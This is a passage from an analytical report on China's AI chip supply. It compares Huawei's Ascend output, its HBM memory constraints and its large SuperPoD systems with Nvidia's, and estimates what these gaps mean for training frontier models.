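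Aishengna's output is small next to that of ASML, which shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling*. The Chinese machines are less reliable than ASML's, still need testing and require some critical parts from Japan. Domestic suppliers have also caused delays. For now, the machines are mainly useful as insurance in case Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China.

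EUV machines would affect the sophistication gap, but China has only a prototype, which Reuters' sources consider years from production. Chinese DUV machines could help SMIC make more 7 nm wafers before 2031, but SMIC would probably still need multipatterning for anything denser.

### Memory after 2026

Epoch AI's production forecast depends mainly on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. For this, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection of 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. CXMT is building enough factories to make this possible. Downing counts three in operation, each with a capacity of around 100,000 wafers a month, and three more under construction or in planning that could bring total capacity past 600,000 a month. The largest, in Shanghai, should reach volume production in 2027.

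More DRAM wafers will not necessarily mean more HBM. CXMT also has to equip lines to etch vertical wires and stack dies, and then increase the share of stacks that work. Raising its HBM3E yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple output from the same number of wafers.

Huawei will also have to share CXMT's HBM3E memory. T-Head and Cambricon could use it in products as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Epoch AI's forecast already allows for some of this competition.

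Analysts expect that by 2030 CXMT will have tripled its DRAM capacity and will use more than 30% of it for HBM, up from 9% in 2026. Together, these changes would increase its HBM wafer capacity about tenfold.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Year | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, baseline | 2028 | Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | About 1% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, smuggling case | 2028 | Huawei also smuggles ten times as much HBM | About 11% of Nvidia's output |
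| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM | 12 to 18 million H100e |
| McGuire, main case | 2027 | Huawei makes 2 million 950s, Nvidia 10.1 million chips | 1% of Nvidia's output |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | Huawei makes 4 million 950s | 2% of Nvidia's output |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 2026 | All advanced logic capacity goes to Ascend | Over 5 million 910Cs |

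In Epoch AI's baseline projection, Huawei makes about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. The projection excludes chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI saw no sign of such chips in Huawei's plans for 2027 to 2029, but Huawei's September roadmap has since added one, the 960PR.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling scenario implausible. China would have to smuggle in more than $40 billion of HBM in one year, even at the low price Epoch AI assumes.

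The 12 to 18 million H100e in the 2030 case equal 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. They would be a smaller share of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia kept growing. Epoch AI had to guess the Ascend 980's speed and chose 16,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, or 8,000 at 8 bits. Huawei's preliminary figures are 28,000 and 7,200. Using Huawei's figures raises the forecast by 75% for 4-bit work. For 8-bit work, it lowers the forecast by 10%, to about 11 to 16 million H100e.

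Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about logic dies than most analysts, but their forecast of 5 million chips assumes no memory shortage. Those chips would equal 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output. They expected 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs if only Chinese HBM were available, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000 950DTs. They did not foresee how many chips Huawei would make without HBM, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models.

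### Checking the late-2025 forecast

McGuire published his forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, so Epoch AI's 2026 estimates provide an early test:

| For 2026 | McGuire, main case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Share that are 910Cs | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Nvidia's chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
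| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | Under 3% | 4% | 3.8% |

Huawei's chip count is halfway between McGuire's two cases, but its share of computing power is close to his high case, partly because Nvidia is making fewer chips than he assumed. His broader conclusion still holds, because even his high case left Huawei far behind.

His forecast for 2027 now looks somewhat low. He assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, because the 960 was not due until the last quarter. If half of Huawei's 2027 chips were 960s with twice the TPP, his range of 1% to 2% would become 1.5% to 3%. Limited memory supply could cancel that gain, because each 960DT needs so much memory.

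### Why a forecast of holdings looks so different

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031. China's share of production could still be much lower, because the 15% figure doesn't measure production.

Europe 2031 counts computing power in gigawatts, the electricity that AI data centres can draw. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China's share is higher in gigawatts than in H100 equivalents (H100e). The report puts China at 11.5% of the world total today in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. If the same ratio held in 2031, a 15% share in gigawatts would be about 6.5% in H100e.

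It also counts all the chips China holds, including imported Nvidia chips and everything bought in earlier years. Epoch AI's 1% covers one Chinese company's output in one year, made with only Chinese HBM, and compares it with Nvidia's output rather than the world's.

A 15% share for China is still a demanding forecast. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. China would have to go from about 3.5 gigawatts to 55, taking 15% of everything added. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the extra 52 gigawatts would power 26 million chips, 17 times Huawei's output in 2026. China would need large imports, very fast growth in its own production, or both. Europe 2031 takes the 15% from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't say how many of the chips would be Chinese.

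### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the main assumptions by how far each could move Huawei's share of Nvidia's output in 2028, starting from Epoch AI's baseline of about 1%. The effects are rough calculations that change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Range | Difference in Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled HBM | None, or ten times the Chinese supply | 11 times |
| Memory in each Rubin Ultra | 256 GB, or 1 TB | 4 times |
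| Yield of Chinese HBM | 25%, or 70% | 2.8 times |
| CXMT's HBM wafers | Still 30,000 a month, or rising to 100,000 | 2 times |
| Rubin Ultra's speed | The same as Rubin's, or double | 2 times |
| Huawei's main chip (at 8 bits) | 960DT, or 970 | 1.8 times |
| Chips without HBM | None, or 750,000 960PRs | 1.8 times |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 50%, or 75% | 1.4 times |
| China's advanced logic wafers | 60,000 a month, or 100,000 | None |

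Smuggling comes first only because the range is extreme. If Huawei smuggled as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, its share would double to about 2%. The Rubin Ultra's memory comes second because Nvidia is also short of HBM.

The most important uncertainty inside China is how many HBM wafers CXMT will produce and at what yield, which together make a more than fivefold difference.

Extra logic wafers would not let China make more AI chips in 2028, because memory runs out first. Epoch AI's baseline implies enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for roughly 900,000 960DTs. If each 960DT needs twice as much silicon as a 950, SMIC could supply the dies with about 8,000 wafers a month.

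That could change by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case is equivalent to 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. If Huawei achieved the 980's extra 8-bit speed through a 20% gain in density and used more silicon for the rest, each chip would need about twelve dies the size of the 950's. Making them all at the yields assumed earlier would take 75,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, roughly all of the 100,000-wafer target. Halving SMIC's defect density would reduce that to between 44,000 and 66,000.

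## Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

AI developers care about how quickly a whole system finishes a job, not how fast each chip is. A company with slow chips can therefore try to compete by using more of them, and Huawei has based its AI strategy on this approach.

### Huawei's case

CGTN (2025) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, conceded in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei made up the difference with mathematics and by linking chips into clusters. Three months later, Xu (2025) explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that Huawei had decided to concentrate on connecting more chips because it had no access to advanced process nodes. It had been working on the links, which it calls UnifiedBus, since 2019.

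Huawei sells the result as a SuperPoD, or supernode. The general term is "scale-up domain", meaning a group of chips that share the fastest available links and so can work almost as one machine. Chips in different domains exchange data over a slower network.

Liao, a commentator on Chinese technology, makes the fullest case for this approach in the essay *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*. Liao argues that Western analysts compare individual chips when they should compare whole systems, and that Chinese companies must choose between a less efficient system and none because they can't reliably buy Nvidia's best products. Liao accepts that the stability and real-world utilization of the largest systems are still unproven.

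Huawei can at least build such systems in volume. In September 2025, Xu counted more than 300 SuperPoDs with 910C chips, and a year later the company put the number above 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) says the 1,000 units are the newer Atlas 950. That must be a mistake if it means full-sized systems, because 1,000 of them would contain 8.2 million chips, more than five times Huawei's output for 2026.

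### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

The 910C system is best known as CloudMatrix 384, the name of the cloud service that Huawei runs on it. It links 384 chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's closest equivalent in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that each Ascend was about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but that having five times as many more than made up for it:

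| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| HBM capacity (terabytes) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 times |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |

The 300 PFLOPS figure, which Xu gave as a maximum, is slightly high. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper by Huawei engineers, reports inference results that imply a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS per chip with 8-bit integers, and so about 752 with 16-bit numbers. For 384 chips, that comes to 289 PFLOPS.

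Dividing power by speed gives the energy each system uses per operation:

CloudMatrix 384: 559,000 watts ÷ (300 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹² joules

GB200 NVL72: 145,000 watts ÷ (180 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻¹² joules

Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy for the same arithmetic, based on power figures from Liao's essay. Patel and colleagues put the power ratio at 4.1 and the energy ratio at 2.5. The subtitle of their article gives the energy ratio as 2.6, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports it as 2.3, but these differences are too small to matter here.

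Connecting the chips uses some of the extra energy. Based on their power ratings, a 910C uses just under twice as much energy per operation as a B300. At 700 watts each, the system's 384 Ascend chips draw 269 kilowatts, less than half of its total of 559. Processors, switches, optical links and other equipment use the rest.

These ratios are for 16-bit arithmetic, which favors Huawei. The 910C can double its speed with 8-bit integers, but only Blackwell can drop further to 4-bit numbers. The comparison is also specific to 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

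Huawei's competitor to Rubin is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. It would reach about 16,400 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, compared with 2,520 for a rack of 72 Rubin chips at their training speed. Huawei would need 114 times as many chips for 6.5 times the speed. Xu put the chip ratio at 56.8 in his speech because Nvidia was then counting the rack's 144 dies instead of its 72 packages.

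### Communication, switches and assembly

Chips that share a calculation have to combine their results. In a common method, each of N chips starts with its own version of the same D bytes of results, and all of them need the total. Each chip then has to send:

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × D bytes

Each chip sends about 1.97D of data in a group of 72 and 1.99D in a group of 230, the number of 910Cs that match 72 Nvidia Blackwells in 16-bit speed. Both groups finish the arithmetic at the same time, but a 910C can send only 0.4 terabytes a second to the rest of its system, compared with 0.9 for a Blackwell, so the exchange takes the 910Cs about 2.3 times as long. Programs can reduce this delay by calculating and communicating at the same time. In other kinds of exchange, each chip's share of the data shrinks as more chips join.

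Zuo and colleagues measured how much communication between Huawei's chips slows as more of them work together. They tested the step in which chips send pieces of text to the parts of a model, called experts, that process them. Each die achieved 71 gigabytes a second when 8 dies took part and 54 when 256 did, a drop of 24%. The speed of Nvidia's H800, communicating over a conventional network between servers, fell only 15%, from 46 to 39. Huawei's system was still faster, but the H800 is an older chip and the test did not use the much faster links inside Nvidia's newer racks.

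Extra chips also need extra network equipment. Each of CloudMatrix's 48 servers holds eight Ascends and seven switch chips, and another 112 switch chips connect the servers. The system has 448 switch chips in total for 384 AI chips. It also has 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, which are cheaper and more reliable but can't reach across 16 racks. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system of 256 chips with optical links, then dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues.

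Larger systems are also harder to assemble. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with its 72-chip rack, and Epoch AI expects them to be worse in a system with a hundred times as many chips. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 160 cabinets, 32 of them for communications equipment alone, and takes up 1,000 square metres. According to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), Huawei said in September 2026 that the system was already in large-scale commercial use. This does not necessarily mean that any customer is running all 8,192 chips together. The early December report that Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems suggests that many are not.

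### Failures during long jobs

Training usually runs in lockstep, so one failed chip or link can stop thousands of others. The job then has to go back to its last saved copy. If parts fail independently and at the same rate, the average time between failures in a system is:

time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, gives the example of a network link that fails once in five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, one fails every 26 minutes.

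Their more detailed estimate is for the network of an 8,192-chip cluster. With a conventional network, which relies heavily on optical links, they expect a failure every 13.8 hours. With their own design, UB-Mesh, which uses mostly short electrical cables, they expect one every 98.5 hours. If the number of links per chip stays the same, these times shrink in proportion as the cluster grows:

| Chips in the cluster | Conventional network | UB-Mesh |
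|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 110 hours | 788 hours |
| 8,192 | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |
| 27,000 | 4.2 hours | 30 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.1 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 524,288 | 13 minutes | 1.5 hours |

The third row shows the drawback of using weaker chips. It takes about 27,000 Huawei 910Cs to match the 16-bit speed of 8,192 Nvidia Blackwells, so the network would fail more than three times as often.

Liao and colleagues note that training Meta's Llama 3 took 54 days on about 16,000 chips. At the rates in the table, a conventional network of that size would fail about 190 times in 54 days, and a UB-Mesh network about 26 times. These estimates exclude failures of the chips themselves.

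The time lost also depends on how quickly engineers can repair the system:

share of time available = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

Liao and colleagues assume that each repair takes 75 minutes. An 8,192-chip cluster would then be available 92% of the time with the conventional network and 99% with UB-Mesh. A job using 524,288 chips would have a working network only 55% of the time, even with UB-Mesh. That would rise to 88% if Huawei's monitoring tools cut each repair to 13 minutes, as the engineers expect. These figures leave out the time chips spend repeating work done since the last saved copy.

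The UB-Mesh estimates may not apply to the Atlas 950, because optical links connect all its cabinets. Xu said Huawei had made these links 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to another path within 100 billionths of a second of a fault. Optical links account for 91% of the expected failures in the conventional network, so cutting their failure rate to a hundredth would lengthen the time between failures from 13.8 hours to about 136. Huawei has a strong commercial interest in the reliability claim, and only long jobs on full-sized systems can test it.

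UB-Mesh also includes one spare chip for every 64, ready to take over from a failed one. This saves time but requires 128 extra chips in a system of 8,192.

### Why advertised bandwidths are hard to compare

Nvidia's NVL72 has a non-blocking network, meaning any chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all 72 are sending at once. One test for this is to split the chips into two halves and have every chip in one half send data to a partner in the other. In the NVL72, 36 chips can send 0.9 terabytes a second each, and the network can carry the total of about 32 terabytes a second. CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, at 0.4 terabytes a second per chip.

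Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can extend this to thousands of chips, and UB-Mesh, Huawei's published design for 8,192 chips, connects them in layers instead. Each rack holds 64 chips in an eight-by-eight grid. Every chip links directly to the seven others in its row and the seven in its column, and reaches the remaining 49 through another chip. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, with direct links between racks in the same row or column. Another layer of switches joins eight pods.

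Data can travel quickly between neighbouring chips, but to reach a distant chip it has to pass through several links shared with other chips. In the UB-Mesh design, only 16 of a chip's 72 data lanes normally lead out of its rack.

The two companies' headline figures therefore describe different things:

| System | Advertised speed per chip (TB/s, both directions) | Speed in one direction (TB/s) | What the speed describes |
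|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 1.8 | 0.9 | Data to any chip in the system |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 3.6 | 1.8 | Data to any chip in the system |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 2 | 1.0 | Data into the shared network |

If the Atlas 950 divides its lanes as UB-Mesh does, each chip can send only about 0.2 terabytes a second out of its rack. That would be far slower than the links inside Nvidia's rack, but about twice the 0.1 terabytes a second that a Blackwell chip can send out of its rack. So Nvidia has the better network for a job that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei may have the better one for a job that needs several hundred.

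Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 would have 62 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin rack. He calculated this by adding up what all 8,192 chips can send and receive, which comes to 16.4 million gigabytes a second. Nvidia's chips can use their total bandwidth whatever the pattern of traffic, but Huawei's can use theirs only if most data stays close to where it started. Huawei hasn't published test results for the bandwidth between two halves of the system, which would show how much data it can carry over longer distances.

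Layering may slow training only slightly, because most of the traffic can stay local. In a large model that Liao and colleagues analysed, 97% of the traffic came from two ways of splitting work that engineers can usually confine to nearby chips. In their simulations of 8,192 chips, direct links within racks gave 93% to 96% of the training speed of a fully switched network. Layering between racks reduced speed by less than another 1% and cut the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%. The result is plausible, but it comes from Huawei's own simulator, and models with very many experts need more long-distance communication.

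American companies build large domains too. Google links 9,216 of its latest TPUs in one system, more than the Atlas 950 links, and also accepts that communication depends on where each chip sits. Nvidia plans a 576-chip domain for 2028. The size of Huawei's next domain is less clear. In 2025 Huawei planned to link 15,488 chips in the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, but NDTV Profit reports that the company's new optical technology would allow up to 4,000. The technology places optical parts close to the processors, which saves energy and raises speed. If 4,000 is the limit for the whole domain, Huawei has settled for a smaller system than it planned.

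### Does cheap power help?

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but has enough electricity. Since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid, so Huawei can use optical links and inefficient chips that would be harder to justify in the United States.

Making up for weaker chips with more of them uses extra electricity, which costs between 4% and 5% of the chips' price each year. To match one GB200 NVL72 in 16-bit speed, Huawei needs 60% of a CloudMatrix, or about 230 chips, which draws 335 kilowatts instead of 145. Over a year, the difference is about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $170,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents each. The 230 chips cost about $3.8 million at September 2026 prices.

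The extra power needed nationwide is also manageable. At CloudMatrix's rate of 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.7 gigawatts, compared with about 0.7 gigawatts for the same computing power from Blackwell racks. The extra gigawatt would be a lot for one site, but it is small for a country that has added the equivalent of the entire US grid in about 15 years.

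Power would become a problem only if China had far more chips. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output with CloudMatrix systems would take 44 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres could draw at the start of the year. It would also take 30 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which the company would need 20 years to make at its 2026 rate. China's plentiful electricity therefore makes up for most of its chips' inefficiency, but not for the shortage of chips.

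### Large systems use up scarce chips

Chips used to make one system larger are unavailable for other systems. The 230 Huawei 910Cs needed to match one NVL72 contain 460 logic dies and 1,840 stacks of HBM, compared with 144 logic dies and 576 stacks in Nvidia's 72 chips. Huawei is making up for weak logic by using more than three times as many HBM stacks, with about twice the total capacity, and HBM is the part it finds hardest to get.

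Huawei's newer systems need even more chips to match Nvidia's. Huawei would need about 1,260 of its 950DT chips to match a single Rubin rack in 4-bit training speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of these chips in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs, which together would equal about 250 Rubin racks.

Xu announced Huawei's largest planned system, a SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs, for the last quarter of 2026. It would need 524,288 950DTs, 1.6 times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

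Good system design can raise the computing power that a given number of chips delivers, but only within limits:

delivered computing power = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilization

A larger domain can improve utilization by reducing the time chips spend waiting, and it can leave fewer chips without work. When Zuo and colleagues simulated customers' jobs of various sizes, a 384-chip domain had over 94% of its chips assigned to a job, compared with under 91% for a 224-chip domain. But utilization can't exceed 100%. Even if Huawei's chips reached that and Nvidia's reached only 40%, the 26-fold gap in total output would still be about tenfold.

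A SuperPoD can close the sophistication gap for the customer who gets one, but it leaves fewer chips for everyone else. Huawei could fill 39 SuperPoDs in 2026, and DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would use about 20 SuperPoDs' worth of chips.

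## What the gaps mean for training frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world when it comes out, and training one is the largest single job that AI chips do. Its size follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with chips that work in FP8 and achieve 35% of their peak speed. The H100's FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOPS and the Ascend 950DT's is 1,000, so the developer needs:

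10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 167,000 H100s

10²⁷ ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 331,000 Ascend 950DTs

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. One training run would use slightly more than that entire output for over three months. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia produces the same amount of computing power in less than three days.

About 67,000 of Nvidia's B300s or about 19,000 Rubins could do the same work. At September 2026 prices, the 950DTs would cost $12.3 billion and the B300s $2.7 billion. Huawei's older 910C does not support FP8, so a developer would need 440,000 of them working in 16-bit arithmetic, again about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the year.

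### How large frontier runs are

Estimates of the compute used in current frontier training runs are indirect. The largest known run in Epoch AI's list trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs should now be well past 10²⁷ operations.

Two estimates for 2026 are close to that figure. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the year's largest pretraining run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and guesses that the model was Anthropic's Mythos 5. (Pretraining is the first and usually the most demanding stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from trillions of tokens of data.) *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ operations each for Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

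Both start from the hardware that developers probably had. A reader commenting on *My picture of the present in AI* objects that Nvidia's Huang showed a "GPT-MoE" with only 2 trillion parameters in a 2026 presentation, a fifth of the size that Nesov assumes for the largest model. This is a fair objection to the estimated model sizes, but it matters less for the estimated compute, because a developer can use the same number of operations to train a smaller model on more data.

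### Lower utilization

Many runs achieve much less than 35% of peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300s and 18% on average over the run. For Ascends, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) starts from the 30% that Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 chips. Failures, restarts and communication delays then leave only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time for useful training.

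Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 49 days. Each chip would deliver about 113 TFLOPS, only 11% of its FP8 peak. Cunningham may have assumed 16-bit training, in which case the same speed would be about 23% of its 16-bit peak.

For 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, these rates give:

| Utilization | Basis | H100s | Ascend 950DTs | Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs |
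|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | The example above | 167,000 | 331,000 | 1.0 times |
| 30% | Huawei's tuned run | 195,000 | 386,000 | 1.2 times |
| 18% | Average in the Beam report | 325,000 | 643,000 | 2.0 times |
| 11% | Cunningham's 950DT example | 532,000 | 1,052,000 | 3.3 times |

Nvidia's and Huawei's chips may differ in utilization. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 (the B300 as installed in Nvidia's rack systems) does eight to ten times as much training as a 950DT, although its peak FP8 performance is only about five times as high. If so, software and reliability nearly double the sophistication gap for training.

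A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer. With 100,000 950DTs at 35% utilization, the run would last 331 days instead of 100. But if frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest American runs would nearly triple in size during the extra 231 days.

### One run and a whole research programme

Chip sophistication determines how difficult and expensive a single training run is. Weaker chips require a bigger cluster, which has more links that can fail and more communication to coordinate. The run also costs several times as much. A rich or state-backed company can accept these difficulties and costs if it can get the chips.

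A training run of 10²⁷ operations depends on having enough chips in one place or closely connected. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of 910B and 910C chips. At 35% of their 16-bit peak, these chips would take about 413 days to complete the run. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the same utilization in FP8, all of Colossus 2 could finish the run in about two weeks.

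The final training run is also only a small part of the work. Developers train many small models before it to test designs and data, and train the model further after it. Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches a similar conclusion from the finances of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

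If the final run takes 10²⁷ operations and everything else takes four times as much, the developer needs about 229,000 H100e, or 453,000 950DTs, running at 35% utilization for a full year. That is only about a third more chips than the final run alone needs, because the experiments can be spread over the months when the big cluster would otherwise be free. The experiments can also run at different sites and on different companies' chips, so Cambricon's or Baidu's chips can do some of the work instead of Huawei's.

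Experiments done before a training run save compute later. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a company wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. A company short of chips must either test fewer ideas or take a bigger risk on the final run.

American developers have far more computing power available for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI alone was using about as much computing power as ChinaTalk counts in all of mainland China. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have taken about a fifth of the research half for 100 days.

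ChinaTalk roughly estimated China's training demand for the year at 298 million H100e-hours. In FP8 at 35% utilization, that is about 7 × 10²⁶ operations for all developers in the country combined, less than one training run of the size considered here.

Spending shows the same imbalance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

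### Models trained on Chinese chips

The formula leaves out whether a training run can finish. DeepSeek could not finish training R2 on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and extra chips would not have helped.

In June 2026, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. Several developers have since announced runs on domestic hardware, but the announcements cover different stages of training:

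| Model | Developer | Parameters | Chips | Stages on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | Over 50,000, maker not named | All |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Not given | Maker not named | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion (Pro version) | Ascends | Some training, stage not disclosed |

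Parameters are the weights that training adjusts. These counts make the models look more demanding than they were to train. LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many parts. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says it uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and that it learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. A common approximation allows six operations per active parameter and token, two for reading the token and four for working out how to adjust the weights:

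6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

LongCat's training run used a hundredth as many operations as the 10²⁷-operation run. Cunningham estimates that LongCat's 50,000 chips took about 33 days, so at the same speed they would need nine years for the larger run.

Meituan, a delivery company, says LongCat's training run had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error rate). That would be a considerable improvement on DeepSeek's experience with R2. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat the largest model yet to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips. Meituan has not published how long the run took or how fully it used the chips, so the run's efficiency is unknown. It did say that each chip had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, and Cunningham infers from this that the chips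 were Ascend 910Bs or something similar.

The finished model is good but not among the leaders. In Meituan's comparison, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham cites independent benchmarks that place it near lighter models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

China Telecom's run is better documented in one respect, because the company livestreamed the computing status of its Ascends for three days. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model to the chips and raised training speed by 15% to 30%. Even if all 8,192 chips had run for 90 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak, they would have performed only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's earlier Pangu Ultra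 took 1.1 × 10²⁵. Chinese chips have so far completed training runs on the scale of 10²⁵ operations, and nobody has publicly shown a run on them ten times as large.

The evidence on DeepSeek V4 is thinner. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Ascend chips, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which part. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham considers this plausible for serving users and for much of the post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. Having those chips doesn't establish that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them.

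Another team has since post-trained the Pro version on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). Adjusting every parameter puts heavy demands on memory and on the links between chips. Ascend chips can therefore handle a model of this size, but post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining, so failures have less time to accumulate.

On 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said the biggest constraint in building it was limited computing power. MiniMax had redesigned the system to save compute, partly with sparse attention, which skips most of the text that a model would otherwise consider at each step. Yan said overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. His account fits the compute spending that Epoch AI reports, although a founder has a reason to blame a disappointing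 model on chips.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

In late November 2026, Chinese developers lost some of the foreign computing power they had relied on, as the new American licensing rule began to affect data centres abroad. They were also finding it harder to learn from American models.

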